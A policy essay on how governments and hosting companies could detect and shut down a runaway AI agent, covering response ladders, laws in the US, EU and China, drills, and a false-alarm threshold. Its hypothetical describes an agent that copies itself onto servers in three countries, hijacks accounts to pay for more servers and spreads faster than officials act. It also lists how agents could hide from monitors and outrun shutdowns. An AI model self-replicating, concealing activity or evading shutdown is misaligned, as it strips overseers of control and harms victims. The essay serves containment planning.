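The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) identifies gaps at each stage of an emergency, from detection through escalation to containment.

Experts disagree about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs are best. Governments rely on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking. Developers' safety frameworks differ in how they handle escalation, and nobody has set a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment, but they may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

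Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on a definition and detection criteria, track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. Developers should write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

Governments have since acted on some of this. US agencies have defined a control incident, and California requires some reports. OpenAI's handling of the June alert supports the criticism of escalation. But most of the containment measures are for developers, and a government may need to act when the developer cannot.

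The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale that could help set thresholds. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

This scale is useful for following a trend over months, but it would be a poor trigger for a shutdown. The first agent to copy itself onto outside servers might count as an isolated incident, and by level 5 a shutdown order would probably come too late. The trigger should be a single event, such as an agent breaking into other systems from machines its operator cannot reach.

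### Ways to cut off a runaway agent

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise to the most disruptive:

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the agent | Developer or operator | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
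| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data-centre companies | They miss a connection, or the legal authority is unclear |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Back-up power takes over, or the agent moves abroad |

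A developer can act quickly while it still hosts the model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. But the order was an export control and would not have reached a copy on an unknown third party's server.

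Cutting a data centre's electricity is an unreliable way to stop an AI agent. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it fast enough, and that the realistic route is through the courts. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on back-up power. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a US emergency order in October that allows a distributor to move large customers onto back-up supplies, which protects the grid but would not stop an agent running in those data centres.

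New legal powers would help with some kinds of AI more than others. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the AI in 972 of them. In 632 of those, someone could have stopped the AI if the technology had been built or they had had the authority. Authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For autonomous systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, so the figures provide little evidence about agents that might copy themselves.

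Perez found only seven binding requirements about stopping AI among 40 laws, standards and company frameworks. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The EU assigns that task to the people operating or overseeing the system, not to a public authority, although the Commission can separately order a model's recall.

RAND has also considered what the United States could do alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme measures:

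- *An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space* might damage the AI's hardware, but nobody knows how much. It could also wreck the infrastructure people need and provoke a nuclear war.
- *A global internet shutdown* would disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete.
- *Specialised AI that hunts the rogue system* is speculative and might itself get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention therefore matters most. The study is preliminary and leaves out local measures such as disconnecting one data centre. Its conclusion about reliability applies to an AI that has already spread everywhere, which is a good reason to be able to act while there are only a few copies.

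### Copies on rented servers in three countries

Suppose a small advertising firm in Ohio runs an agent on an open-weight model, so no developer can switch it off remotely. The agent has a payment card and an instruction to keep the firm's campaigns going. It rents servers in Virginia, Frankfurt and Shanghai through resellers and puts a copy of itself on each. The copies break into other advertisers' accounts to pay for more campaigns. The firm notices odd behaviour and deletes the original, but does not know about the copies.

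Advertisers with strange charges would probably notice first, and they would report them as ordinary fraud. Hosting companies would see customers running a language model on rented servers, which is normal. Hugging Face spotted its intruders within days, but Services Australia took almost three months to notice its break-in.

An advertiser's logs would show the address of a server, and the host's records would show who had rented it. If that was a reseller, as it might be, the reseller would have to look up the payment card. Each company could do this within hours, but many would wait for a legal request. Under EU rules that took effect in August 2026, criminal investigators can require a service provider to hand over customer data within ten days, or within eight hours if lives or critical infrastructure are in immediate danger. Hijacked advertising accounts would hardly qualify as such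 an emergency. The United States and Germany belong to a cybercrime convention whose members staff contact points around the clock, but China does not.

A hosting company can stop a copy without identifying the operator, by suspending an account that breaks its terms of service. This is the fastest lawful option in all three countries. Investigators still need the operator's name, because the operator's card statement may lead them to the other servers.

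If the host in Virginia refused, prosecutors or a victim could go to court. In 2021 a US court let the FBI delete malicious code that hackers had left on hundreds of private servers, but this happened more than a month after the break-ins became public. In Germany, police can generally act against an immediate danger without a court order, though it is uncertain how they would apply that power to an AI agent. The host in Shanghai would probably obey an official order quickly, but Chinese officials would first have to believe a foreign warning.

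The times below are rough estimates, partly based on the incidents of 2026:

| Step | What exists | What is only proposed | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the copies | Reports from victims and hosts | Government tracking of computing resources | Days to months |
| Identify the operator | Company records and police requests | Identifiers for agents | Hours with cooperation, otherwise weeks or longer |
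| Stop the copy in Virginia | Suspension by the host, or a court order | Federal emergency power over hosts | Hours if the host agrees, days to weeks through a court |
| Stop the copy in Frankfurt | Suspension by the host, or general police powers | Public power to stop a running AI system | Hours to days |
| Stop the copy in Shanghai | Suspension by the host, or an order from Chinese officials | Agreed procedure for foreign requests | Hours after officials decide, but the decision could take weeks |

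Delay matters most if the agent can keep copying itself. If every copy set up one more each day, three copies would become 24 after three days and 384 after a week. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Stopping the three copies one at a time could also fail.

Rented servers cost money, however, and a bank can block a card within minutes. This would slow the copying while officials contacted the hosts, although servers the agent had already paid for would keep running. Blocking the card would fail if the copies had stolen enough money from other advertisers to keep renting servers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a shutdown as fairly straightforward while an AI is confined to data centres, and much harder once it has spread to personal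 computers.

### China's arrangements

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. That seems plausible, but the listing does not specify whom a hosting company should call or which servers an official should disconnect.

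China's deadlines for reporting cyber incidents are much shorter than the American and European deadlines for AI incidents. Under national measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report an incident that is serious enough within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. The duty depends on how serious the effects are, so an agent that escaped without doing much damage might go unreported, as it might in California.

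Two of the seven binding stop requirements that Perez counted in individual laws come from Chinese rules, one on generative AI services and one on AI that imitates human interaction. Both are aimed at services, and the copy in Shanghai offers none to the public, so officials would need other powers. China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security emergency, with approval from the State Council, the country's cabinet. Restricting communications across a whole area would be an extremely blunt way to stop one server.

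The safety frameworks are voluntary. The second version of the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. A Chinese technical standards document that Perez examined, which has no legal force, also discusses the ability to halt AI. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI updated their framework for managing frontier risks in July 2026.

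Chinese officials have broad powers, so they could probably make a domestic host act faster than American officials could. But those powers also make abuse easier, and foreign governments have little way of knowing how China would use them in an AI emergency.

### Contacts between governments

None of the international bodies for AI can order a shutdown. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and publishes reports. The network of national AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, runs joint tests. Its members could help analyse a captured agent, but the network cannot compel a company or government to act. China was not a founding member.

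China has promoted another organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai in July. A statement from the chair of that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference called for international crisis-management mechanisms, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

The same assessment looked at how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. About 40% had relatively stable arrangements for responding to incidents and recovering from them. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. The ratings are based on public information, so they would miss secret plans, but foreign officials could not use a secret plan to find out whom to contact.

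In practice, a government would use channels built for other purposes. Police forces have cybercrime contacts, national computer emergency teams exchange technical warnings, and leaders can telephone each other. These channels can carry a warning, but they do not settle who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* identifies this as the institutional question.

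International health rules offer a partial model for AI emergencies. Countries must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency, and its director-general can declare one after consulting experts. The declaration gives governments a common signal, but it does not let the organisation close a border or a factory. An equivalent system for AI could have similarly limited powers.

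The harder problem is that governments may not trust each other's requests to disconnect a server. A Chinese official asked to disconnect one in Shanghai might suspect that the United States wanted to disrupt a competitor or learn what was on the machine, and an American official might suspect the same of a Chinese request. The requesting government could send digital fingerprints of the agent's files, which the host could compare with the server's contents without giving the requesting government access. This check would fail if the agent had rewritten its files, so the request should also include records of the attack.

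The World Internet Conference recommends cross-border specialist contact points, with criteria for escalation and deadlines for replies. Governments could set these up without agreeing on how to regulate AI. Scientists have already found common ground, with American and Chinese experts both contributing to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. In it, the Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that preparing society for failures has become a separate research priority. The accompanying report on agents includes interruptibility among its ten principles.

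### What a drill revealed

In 2025, RAND ran four two-hour exercises to test how American decision-makers might respond to uncontrolled AI (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

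Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China from further military action if it had attacked, but wanted its help to secure networks quickly if a rogue agent was responsible. They thought doing both would be very difficult. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

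In every exercise, participants wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the government could do so. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with the many companies involved, some of them foreign. They also wanted better estimates of the economic damage a shutdown would cause. In two exercises, discussing built-in shutdown switches raised concerns about security and civil rights.

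Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The organisers told the participants in the second half that AI was responsible, so the exercise did not test how long it would take to find out. No one had to disconnect a real server. The exercise is good evidence that the participants lacked a plan, but it cannot show whether any particular plan would work.

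A more practical drill would put a harmless program on rented servers in several countries and time how long officials took to find and stop it. The hosts would have to agree beforehand, but their night staff would not know the date. The test would probably reveal mundane problems like the unread inbox that delayed OpenAI's warning to Services Australia.

### Emergency powers and false alarms

Giving officials the power to order a rapid shutdown is reasonable only if the power is narrow. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *B* the net harm that a shutdown would prevent if it is real, and *C* the harm that the shutdown would do if it is false. Judged by expected harm alone, the order is worthwhile if:

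*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose wrongly suspending an AI agent's server account would cost $10,000, and rightly suspending it would prevent $1 million of damage. Officials should then suspend the account even if the chance of a real emergency is only about 1%. If they could stop the agent only by switching off a data centre, at a cost of $100 million, they would need to be about 99% sure the emergency was real. A 1% chance would justify that shutdown only if it would prevent about $10 billion of damage in a real emergency.

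The weak point is *B*, because frightened officials can justify almost any action by imagining a large enough disaster. A law should therefore require evidence both of the expected harm and that the agent is out of control. A mistake can also harm people as well as cost money. If a data centre holds a hospital's patient records, doctors who lose access to them may give someone the wrong drug.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If officials reviewed 1,000 alerts a year, two of them real, a test that caught both but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would lead them to order about 22 shutdowns, about 20 of them by mistake. Hosting companies would soon start consulting lawyers before complying.

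People may not use a stop button even when one is available. Perez describes a man who became trapped on an escalator near Boston in February 2026. People passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. An official with an unclear mandate could similarly hesitate to shut down an AI system if doing so might disrupt a hospital. This is another reason to agree on the criteria for a shutdown in advance and practise carrying one out.

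The risk of abuse is a more serious objection, since governments have often cut internet access during protests and elections. The order against Anthropic's models concerned security, not a runaway agent, but it illustrates the danger of secrecy. The government did not publish the order or disclose a specific national-security finding. It cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, but Anthropic considered the method narrow and already known. Anthropic restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method. The government may have been right, but outsiders had too little information to judge. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

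Lawmakers have begun to propose emergency powers over AI. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July. In November, California and Congress produced three more proposals within a week, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. None had become law by 23 November, and the Bureau criticises them for undefined triggers and untested controls.

A better law would let a designated official order a host to disconnect particular servers or accounts, under these conditions:

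- The official has evidence that an agent is outside its operator's control and is causing serious harm or is about to.
- The host cuts the network connection but preserves the data, so that investigators can examine the agent and the owner can recover from a mistake.
- The order expires after 72 hours unless a judge extends it.
- The official states what the owner must show before reconnecting the servers.
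- The government publishes its reasons once it is safe to do so, and compensates customers if the alarm was false.

Seventy-two hours gives investigators time to examine a server but makes it difficult for a government to silence a company for long. A judge should have to approve the shutdown of a whole data centre beforehand, except when lives are in immediate danger. The host should also first move the systems of hospitals and emergency services to other machines if it can. Officials would sometimes lose valuable hours to these requirements, but a host can usually isolate a few servers in the meantime.

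Preparation can also reduce the harm that a shutdown does. Hospitals and utilities could prepare to run essential services for a day or two without AI or a particular data centre, and test this regularly. These preparations would also help in an ordinary power cut, and would matter more if damaging AI incidents became a persistent feature of life, as *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests they may. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. If it were impossible, a shutdown order would be useless, and the main protection left would be earlier investments to limit what an AI could attack.
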